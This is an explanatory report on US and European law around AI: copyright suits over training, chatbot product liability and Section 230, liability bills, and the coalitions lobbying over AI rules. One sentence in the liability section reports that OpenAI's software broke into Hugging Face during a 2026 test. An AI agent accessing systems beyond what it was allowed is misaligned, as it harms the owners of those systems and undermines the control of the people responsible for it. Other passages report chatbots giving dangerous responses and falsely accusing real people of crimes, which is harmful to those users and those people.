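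Google's 2008 settlement over book scanning could have affected competition much more than the *Bartz* settlement. Google agreed to pay $125 million to end the lawsuits, and the deal would have let it sell access to millions of out-of-print books whose copyright owners nobody could find. A judge rejected it in 2011, partly because no competitor could have obtained the same rights. The *Bartz* settlement covers only past conduct, so it gives Anthropic no such advantage.

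### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered a much simpler product than Claude or Llama. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers that answered questions with passages from court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw, a competing service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. A contractor for Ross used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions and rated the possible answers as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Ross trained its software on the questions and rated answers.

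In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left fair use for a jury to decide, but in 2025 he reversed that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The Third Circuit upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes to build a direct competitor with a very similar purpose.

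Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, since the software used them only in training. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* why this argument failed. The judges looked at the finished product's purpose and concluded that, like Westlaw, it helped people find relevant law. That made the use "minimally transformative, at best". The judges also held that "ease is not a justification for copying", since Ross could have written its own questions from the ten million free court opinions it had.

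The court stressed that Ross's software was not generative AI and wrote nothing new. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning on generative models almost immediately. The reasoning could apply to some uses of a model and not others. The same chatbot may summarise this morning's news, which serves much the same purpose as a newspaper, and fix a spreadsheet, which does not.

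Ross asked all the Third Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" throughout, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The judges refused on 2 December, and *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ross will now ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Supreme Court accepts only a small share of such requests. Until the Supreme Court acts, the ruling binds only federal trial courts in the Third Circuit, but most of the large AI cases are in California and New York.

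### The *New York Times* case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers have joined the dispute. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Stein had not yet ruled in early November and that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. If each work counted separately, the minimum damages would be $8.1 billion, but a court might treat a whole day's newspaper as one work.

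The federal government supports the AI companies. It told Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers replied that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. Rijo writes that the foundation considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

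No decision had been reported by early December. Whoever loses will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, which decided the Google Books case. If the Second Circuit found the training fair and the Supreme Court left *Ross* in place, both appeals courts could be right, though people might describe them as divided, because this case is about a general chatbot and *Ross* is about a search engine built to replace the product it learned from.

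### London and Munich

Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy, but the judge rejected this argument because the model does not store any pictures.

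A week later a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. The judges concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. They held that the EU exception for copying to analyse text and data did not cover memorised works. Both were first-instance rulings, so higher courts could still reverse them.

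The difference between the London and Munich rulings affects how far a developer can avoid a strict copyright law by training its model in another country. Japan has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019, so a company could train a model there and, under the London ruling, probably sell it in Britain. But under the Munich ruling, a model that had memorised German songs would infringe copyright in Germany wherever the company had trained it.

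### How buying licences can create a duty to buy them

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), the law professor James Gibson described another way a copyright rule can grow. Fair use is hard to predict and the penalties for getting it wrong are high, so cautious companies pay for licences they may not need. Courts then see that a market for such licences exists. Because the fourth fair use factor concerns harm to markets, the next company that copies without paying appears to have deprived the owner of a fee. That company loses, and more companies decide to pay. Gibson called this doctrinal feedback. One of his main examples was the film industry, where producers seek permission even for a poster in the background of a scene.

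Suppose an AI developer is 90% sure that training on a certain book is fair use. A licence costs $3,000, and losing in court would cost $30,000. The expected cost of refusing to pay is 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so a developer who dislikes risk will buy the licence even though it is probably unnecessary. If a judge later cites such purchases and the developer's confidence falls to 70%, the expected cost of refusing rises to $9,000. The owner can then raise the price, and bolder developers will start paying too, even though neither Congress nor a higher court has changed the law.

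Judges noticed the circularity long ago. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own files. The Second Circuit ruled against Texaco partly because publishers had set up an organisation that sold photocopying licences. A dissenting judge objected that this market would exist only if courts first rejected Texaco's fair use defence. The majority tried to limit the problem by counting only licensing markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

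In 2006 the same court added a more effective limit. A publisher had tried to license old Grateful Dead concert posters for an illustrated history of the band, failed to agree on a price, and printed small versions anyway. The court held that this use was transformative, and that copyright owners cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use just because someone was willing to pay. So whether the feedback can operate depends largely on whether the use is transformative under the first factor.

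The AI rulings have followed this pattern so far:

| Ruling | Was the training transformative? | Did lost licence fees count? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz*, 2025 | Yes | No | Settled without an appeal ruling |
| *Kadrey*, 2025 | Yes | No | Trial ruling, binding on no other court |
| *Ross*, trial court, 2025 | No | Yes | Upheld on appeal |
| *Ross*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Minimally, at best | Direct competition appears to have decided the factor | Rehearing refused, Supreme Court request planned |
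| *New York Times* | Undecided | Undecided | No ruling reported |

Of the three judges, only Bibas accepted harm to a market for AI training licences as a reason against fair use. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he found a threat both to Westlaw's own business and to Thomson Reuters's chance to license its headnotes as training data. Alsup thought such a market might well develop but said the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. Chhabria refused to count lost training fees because doing so would be circular and would let the copyright owner win the fourth fair-use factor every time.

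Thomson Reuters's argument on appeal was an example of what Gibson had described. The company had refused to license its headnotes to Ross, which then paid a contractor for training material. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters cited that payment as evidence of a market for AI training data. Ross replied that there could be no such market because it was the only company that had used headnotes for AI. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, in a brief joined by the Writers Guild of America West, also claimed that Ross had undermined an established licensing market.

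The only appeals ruling on AI training, from the Third Circuit, does not seem to have adopted the feedback argument. Mills reports that the court accepted the argument and made licensing markets decisive, but this is probably wrong. The court's summary of its reasons mentions the similar purpose and the direct competition, and Brinsa's account of the fourth factor is about Ross replacing Westlaw.

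Copyright owners are now making the argument in New York, with far more evidence. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, told Stein that "robust" markets for training licences exist. It cited agreements between the *New York Times* and Amazon, between record companies and AI music developers, and between OpenAI and the publisher Axel Springer. The Alliance is thus using OpenAI's own purchase as evidence that the company should have paid others. Sag replies that companies often buy licences to get access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, and that such deals don't prove a broader market exists. He also thinks licensing everything on the internet is impossible.

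Sag is right that a court can learn little about the value of training on an old blog post from a deal for a live news feed. His objection will weaken if companies start buying large bundles of rights for training alone. But AI developers have been less cautious than the film producers Gibson describes. Most copied first and signed deals later, which gave courts time to rule on the practice before a licensing market was well established.

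### Which developers could afford to pay

A rule that developers must buy licences would cost the largest AI companies money but might also protect them from smaller competitors. At $3,000 a book, licensing the 482,000 books in the *Bartz* settlement would cost about $1.45 billion. A start-up with $20 million to spend could license fewer than 7,000 of them. A large company can employ a department to negotiate licences, but Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, warn that negotiating them one by one may itself be too expensive for some developers and copyright owners.

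Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, would not sell Ross a licence to Westlaw's headnotes. It trained its own AI search tool on them, so it had good reason to keep them from a competitor. Ross closed in 2021, more than five years before the appeal ended, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A start-up can therefore fail while the law is uncertain, even if a court would eventually have sided with it. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* shows that newer legal research companies supported Ross in the appeal.

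Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would find it hardest to license training data. They usually earn nothing from each use, so they have no such income to pay royalties with, and copyright owners may not want their work in a model that nobody can withdraw. These developers are also more exposed to claims about memorised text. Researchers led by A. Feder Cooper found in 2025 that one of Meta's downloadable models had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter out such passages, but anyone can remove the filter from a downloaded copy.

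Some open developers could manage without licences. In 2025 a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI collected eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or free to reuse. Small models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's models of similar size from 2023, which is encouraging but left them two years behind the leading companies.

A broad fair use ruling would help all developers, and small ones most. Authors would lose a source of income, but a novelist with three books would receive little even if developers needed licences, whereas a publisher with 50,000 could negotiate a valuable deal. Alsup's approach falls between broad fair use and a licence requirement. A developer may train on a book without a licence but has to get its copy lawfully. Buying half a million second-hand books at $10 each would cost $5 million plus scanning, which many more companies could afford than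 $1.45 billion.

### Whether the result matters for more capable AI

A ruling against AI developers would come after they had trained on most of the disputed material. The US Copyright Act lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, and a judge who followed the Munich court in treating a model as a copy could in principle order a company to delete the model. US judges have broad discretion over such orders, and would probably prefer damages to shutting down a service that millions of people use. Deletion would be impossible for a model that people have downloaded worldwide.

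Developers also now depend less on human writing. They train models on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check, and on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written. Copyright protects how an author expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves, so a model does not infringe by restating what a chemistry textbook explains. A model gets worse when trained repeatedly on only its own output, but researchers have found that mixing in the original human data largely avoids this.

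Training on synthetic data would make a strict ruling less of an obstacle to more capable AI, but would also favour companies that already have strong models. They could use models trained on unlicensed books to write the training data for the next generation. A newcomer would have to pay for the books or for another company's output, and the leading developers' terms of service generally forbid customers from using that output to build competing models. Courts have not decided whether using synthetic data carries any liability for the copyrighted works used to train the model that generated it.

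Fair use may adapt to better AI more easily than most rules, because judges apply the four factors to the facts of each case. A model that can write a publishable novel does more harm to novelists than one that can't, so the fourth factor could favour authors in 2028 even if it favoured developers in 2025. The reasoning in *Ross* would also restrict developers more without any change in the law, since a more capable model can replace more kinds of work. The Copyright Alliance says that earlier fair use cases do not decide later ones, even where the technology is similar. If so, neither side can win permanently in one case. That flexibility would disappear if an appeals court held that training is always transformative, or that it always requires a licence where one is for sale.

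Private licences are also easier to revise than precedents because they usually expire. The AI licence that the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors in 2024, for example, had a three-year term.

Copyright has little direct effect on the most serious dangers of advanced AI. A model trained only on licensed work could still help someone attack a power grid. These cases mainly affect who can afford to build advanced models and how much of the profit goes to the people whose work was used to train them.

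### When Congress has reversed copyright rulings

Fair use is part of a statute, so Congress can change the result of any ruling by amending the Copyright Act. It could declare training lawful, require permission, or let developers train without permission if they pay a fixed fee. It has reversed or softened copyright rulings several times, usually within a decade:

| Ruling | What Congress did | Years later |
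|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls are not copies of sheet music (*White-Smith v. Apollo*, 1908) | Gave composers a fixed royalty, 1909 | 1 |
| Cable companies may relay television broadcasts without paying (*Fortnightly v. United Artists*, 1968) | Required a royalty set by law, 1976 | 8 |
| A biographer may not quote unpublished letters (*Salinger v. Random House*, 1987) | Said that being unpublished does not by itself rule out fair use, 1992 | 5 |
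| Loading software into a computer's memory is copying (*MAI v. Peak*, 1993) | Exempted companies that repair computers, 1998 | 5 |
| Recording television at home to watch later is fair use (*Sony v. Universal*, 1984) | Left the ruling in place | None |

These examples are old, and they overstate how often Congress acts because people remember the rulings it changed. In 2014, the legal scholars Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge found that Congress had overridden Supreme Court interpretations of statutes, across all subjects, much less often after 1998.

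A court ruling also changes the policy Congress starts from. If judges set a rule on AI training anywhere inside Krehbiel's gridlock interval, Congress would leave it there, whether it was near the lenient end or the strict end. The model fits copyright only loosely, since authors and AI companies both have supporters in each party. But a bill requiring licences would now also have to get past a president whose administration has argued in court for fair use.

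The piano-roll law shows that a quick correction can become hard to change. While the 1908 case was under way, the piano-roll company Aeolian signed exclusive agreements with many music publishers, expecting composers to win new rights. Congress feared a monopoly, so it gave composers a right to payment but let anyone record a piece, for two cents a copy, once its composer had allowed one recording. A similar rule for AI would stop a company like Thomson Reuters from denying training data to its competitors. But Congress had written the two-cent rate into the piano-roll law, and it didn't change until 1978, when inflation had removed more than 80% of its value.

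## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

Some lawsuits against AI developers concern what a model does rather than how it was trained. Most of these rely on tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongly caused the injury. State judges made much of tort law case by case, so the first rulings on chatbots could influence many later ones. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, whether the First Amendment protects its answers, and whether Section 230 covers them.

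Some mistaken rulings on chatbot liability would be easier to correct than others. If courts decided that chatbots were not products, a state legislature could pass a law defining them as products. If courts extended Section 230 to chatbots, Congress could amend it, though judging by the statute's history, that would probably take a long time. But if the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment bars most lawsuits over a chatbot's words, no legislature could overrule it. Reversing the ruling would take a later Court decision or a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must approve.

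### Chatbots as products

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's owner, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

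Garcia relied partly on strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. Courts have usually applied this rule to objects, not ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to judge which mushrooms were safe to eat. The judges held that the information in a book is not a product. They said aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because pilots use a chart much like a compass.

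Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A character's habit of claiming to be human is harder to classify, because what a model writes depends on how developers train it. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, since the underlying model had allegedly begun at Google. If other courts agree, companies that supply models for other people's apps could be liable too.

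The order does not bind other judges, and Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE. News that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle this and similar lawsuits came on 7 January 2026, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

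OpenAI's most prominent case began in August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called *Raine v. OpenAI* the first lawsuit of its kind against the company. The parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Under that test, the legal standard rises or falls with what people expect of AI. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the company's reply that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times.

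Many similar cases have followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve of them under joint management (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The lawsuits came from San Francisco and Los Angeles (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). State attorneys general filed eight more on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, so they could win under consumer protection law without any court deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. No verdict in these cases had been reported by early December.

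### Generated text as speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive information. Even so, she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a model should count as speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway added "at this stage", which left her free to change her mind.

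Calvert expects most negligence claims to fail if chatbot output is fully protected speech, because a plaintiff would have to prove incitement, meaning words both intended and likely to cause someone to break the law almost immediately. Calvert thinks the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called Conway's ruling unfortunate.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) sets out the arguments over whether chatbot output should be protected as speech. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that without protection a government could dictate which political views chatbots may express. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh said that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide and that nobody would want a jury to decide whether that was reasonable.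 Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, replied that a chatbot's words come from statistical correlation and express nobody's thoughts. The law professor Mary Anne Franks added that even genuine speech can be unlawful, as threats are.

Branum is right to worry about censorship, but a court could prevent it without banning lawsuits. Doctors and lawyers work largely in words, and their patients and clients can still sue over careless advice. If courts treated chatbots similarly, a state could not forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, but it could let a family sue over dangerous medical advice. Judges could also adjust the duty of care as chatbots improve, which they could not easily do under a broad constitutional protection.

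Courts may now face the question again in two lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In one, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the widow of a man killed in the attack told a federal court that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

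### Section 230 and "another information content provider"

Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer only if "another information content provider" supplied it. If ChatGPT invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, nobody else supplied the accusation. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a court treating LiveRamp, a data company, as an information content provider because it was responsible "in whole or in part" for dossiers it sold about people.

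Many chatbot answers are less clear-cut. If a chatbot copies a defamatory sentence from a website word for word, the website's author provided it, and Section 230 may well apply. If it summarises the page and adds an error, the company is at least partly responsible for the error. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* rejects the defence, which a company might raise, that a model only remixes what other people wrote. It argues that this cannot explain a falsehood that existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it, and that people also build their sentences from words they have met before. Paragraph (c)(2) is unlikely to help the company either, since it protects a service for removing other people's material.

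Ron Wyden, who wrote the law with Christopher Cox, said in 2023 that it does not protect generative AI, and Cox told the libertarian magazine *Reason* the same. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested this during the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, using the example of a poem written by AI. This view also fits the text of the statute.

Some lawyers still think a Section 230 defence could succeed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* draws on cases in which courts treated an algorithm as a neutral channel for users' content. The lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts have tended to extend Section 230 as far as they can. They did so for two decades after *Zeran*, but the first rulings on generated text have gone against the defence.

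The clearest ruling came on 24 March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors had lost money to fraudsters who advertised Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's advertising software had taken the fraudsters' ideas and used AI to generate some of the text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 immunity, because language that the software added was "still the creation of Meta". He applied the immunity the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, because the fraudsters alone had written the false claims.

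*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the *Bouck* investors lost anyway in June. If Meta had helped write the advertisements, the lawsuit was about Meta's own false statements to investors, and a 1998 federal law bars most group lawsuits of that kind under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that *Bouck* binds no other court and that the Ninth Circuit may never review it. But Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges are increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity early in a case if AI tools helped create the unlawful content.

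### Defamation cases without the defence

The judges' decisions in the two best-known lawsuits over false statements by chatbots did not depend on Section 230, although both cases should have been good opportunities to test it.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler when a journalist asked it to summarise a lawsuit. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had exchanged evidence. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, and he had not believed the accusation. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer would probably be false.

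Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his case against Google. He alleges that its chatbots falsely accused him of rape, stalking and shooting a man, among other things, in 22 statements between August and October 2025. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not adequately alleged publication, damages or "actual malice" (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility). For this motion, Google assumed that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. In July, Adams (2026) let the case continue in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with Volokh about the case, explains why Section 230 offers no protection for generated text.

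Starbuck could survive this stage easily because Delaware judges ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Adams even accepted for now the chatbot's statement that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck. She considered *Walters* a poor guide because the judge in that case had evidence about the warnings and she did not. She also thought Google's failure to act after Starbuck wrote to its legal department could help prove malice. By contrast, Kenneth Zeran's complaints to AOL had made no difference under Section 230.

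### Which cases companies settle

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter distinguished between "one-shotters" and "repeat players" in court. A one-shotter, such as a bereaved family, usually has one lawsuit and mainly wants to win it. A repeat player, such as a manufacturer or insurer, expects many similar lawsuits, so it has an interest in the precedent as well as the money. It will therefore settle cases that are likely to set a bad precedent for it and fight those likely to set a good one.

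Suppose an AI company faces 1,000 similar claims for $5 million each, and an appeals ruling would raise or lower its chance of losing each one by ten percentage points. The ruling would then raise or lower its expected losses on those claims by $500 million. If the company has a 70% chance of losing the appeal, going ahead will cost it an average of $200 million on the other claims, so it could pay the family five times what they asked for and still save a lot. If its chance of losing is only 30%, going ahead will save it an average of $200 million, so it should refuse to settle.

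The AI cases fit Galanter's account fairly well. OpenAI fought *Walters*, in which nobody had believed the false statement, and won. Character Technologies and Google settled *Garcia*, in which a child had died and they had already lost an important motion. As a result, no appeals court has reviewed Conway's rulings on products and speech. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck dropped an earlier case against Meta. They had settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI.

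Section 230 remains largely untested because most of the defendants chose other arguments. In October 2025 Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had yet invoked it in the cases over harm to teenagers. Companies may be avoiding an early defeat that later plaintiffs would cite, or they may think the defence is weak. The defence also conflicts with some free speech arguments. To claim a speaker's First Amendment rights, a company has to call the output its own expression, but to use Section 230 it has to attribute the output to someone else. Crowell & Moring warn that a company could lose both protections. Character Technologies avoided the conflict by relying on its users' right to listen.

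There are good reasons not to overstate this pattern. Companies also settle to avoid bad publicity or the release of internal documents, and OpenAI was still fighting *Raine* more than a year after the family sued. Settling doesn't erase an earlier ruling, so lawyers can still cite Conway's order. The families' lawyers are also repeat players. Bergman's firm represented Garcia and then helped bring seven lawsuits against OpenAI.

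OpenAI will find it harder to keep these liability questions from reaching appeals courts, because many people are suing it in different places. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or delay a federal lawsuit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut while a related case went ahead in state court, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI could still settle with nearly all the plaintiffs at once, as Meta did with 47 states over social media.

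### Duties that tighten and immunities that don't

A duty to take reasonable care adapts to new technology better than the other rules that courts and legislatures could choose, because courts can make it stricter without a new statute. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible. He reasoned that radios had become cheap and reliable, and that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

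Hand later expressed the duty as a formula. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a $2 million safety test would prevent an accident that costs $1 billion. If a weak model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the accident, the expected loss is $100,000, and the developer can reasonably skip the test. If a more capable model has a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss is $10 million, and skipping the test is negligent. Legal immunity would protect the developer in both cases.

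Court rulings can also fix the limits of a developer's duty of care. If an appeals court held that developers never have a duty to warn people about a dangerous user, that ruling would work much like an immunity until a court overruled it or a legislature changed it. Juries are hard to predict, and a small developer may be unable to afford to prove that it was careful. Those are reasonable arguments for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes listed steps. But if the list is fixed, the company stays protected even after the steps are known to be inadequate.

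Lawmakers have proposed rules of both kinds, and states have enacted a few:

| Measure | Effect on liability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2023 | Denies Section 230 immunity for generative AI | Blocked in the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), 2025 | Applies product liability to AI systems and lets victims sue developers | Not enacted |
| RISE Act (S. 2081), 2025 | Protects developers when professionals use their AI | Not enacted |
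| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas AI law (HB 149) | Gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised risk framework | In force since January 2026 |

The immunity in Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act could become less suitable as professionals rely more on AI. A doctor or lawyer who used an AI tool would remain responsible for mistakes, while the developer would be immune unless it had been reckless or had failed to publish the tool's known limitations. That is sensible if the doctor checks each answer. But a doctor who approves 200 AI diagnoses a day isn't really checking them, and the developer, the only party that could make the tool safer, has little reason to do so. The Texas defence should last better because it refers to the most recent version of a federal framework, so it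 can become stricter without a new statute. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law.

California's rule anticipates agents, which act with little supervision. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's software broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' lawsuits against OpenAI cite the incident. In the summer of 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", even when an agent carries it out. Techdirt notes that it can be hard to tell which person. California's rule and the Ninth Circuit's ruling both make it difficult for a company to escape liability by blaming the software. Congress could still override any of these state rules by displacing state tort law along with state AI laws.

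### Harms too large for a lawsuit

Tort law encourages caution only up to the amount a defendant can pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company worth $20 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $20 million. It would save money by skipping a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk.

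Insurance could fill part of the gap, because insurers would charge more for risky models. But Claims Journal reports that insurers are increasingly interested in excluding AI from their policies. It also reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new kind of legal entity for firms that AI systems run autonomously. Unless such firms had to hold substantial money or insurance, their victims might win in court but collect very little.

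The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. If a company causes a small accident through conduct that also risked a catastrophe, a court could make it pay extra damages for that risk. In the example above, the company would not pay for $980 million of the expected harm. If the same conduct has a 10% chance of causing a small accident, extra damages of $9.8 billion after that accident would make up the difference, and the company could afford them. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the victim's actual loss, so judges might need a new statute before they could award so much. Weil's proposal works only if small accidents usually come before large ones, and iterative deployment depends on the same assumption.

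### Europe's two directives

The European Union has dropped one of its two proposed laws on liability for AI and kept the other. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims who need to prove fault must therefore rely on national law.

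The new Product Liability Directive settles the main question in *Garcia* by defining software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker can be liable without fault for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale while it still controls the software, for example through updates. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a judge can presume either point once the victim has shown that it is likely. Free open-source software is exempt unless a business supplies it commercially.

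Makers can normally still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter a lot for AI, because developers often cannot predict how a model will behave. But the defence weakens as testing improves, so the directive, like a duty of care, can become stricter with experience.

The directive replaces one from 1985 that defined a product as any movable object, and lawyers argued for decades about whether that included software. The old test for a defect, whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, could be applied to new products without much trouble, but the definition took 41 years to change. The new directive generally prevents EU countries from making its rules stricter or looser, so a government that finds them too weak will have to persuade the others to amend them or rely on its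 own law of negligence.

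## The coalitions lobbying over AI rules

An early rule is more likely to last if somebody organises to defend it, as the large internet platforms did with Section 230. AI companies, their investors and their opponents organised before Congress had passed any general law on AI, and they spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Early rules will be hard to change if the same groups keep defending them, but will have less protection if alliances shift from one issue to the next.

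### Who wants what

| Group | What most of its members want | Who often opposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | One national rule, and freedom to train on copyrighted work | State officials, copyright owners |
| Venture investors | Light federal rules that override state laws | State officials, AI safety groups |
| Chip and data-centre companies | Quick permits, plenty of electricity, freedom to export chips | Local residents, and Anthropic on exports |
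| Copyright owners | Payment for training data | Nearly all AI developers |
| Unions | Limits on using AI to replace or monitor workers | Employers |
| Child-safety groups | Age checks, safer chatbots, the right to sue | Chatbot and social media companies |
| State officials of both parties | Freedom to pass their own AI laws | The White House, venture investors |
| AI safety groups | Binding duties on developers of the most advanced models | Venture investors, parts of the White House |

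These groups form different alliances on each issue. In May 2025 forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the ban too. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue in court that training is fair use, though people at the two companies fund opposite sides in elections. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wants to sell more of them to China, while Anthropic wants tighter export controls. Many unions fear that AI will replace workers, but construction unions often support data centres because their members build them.

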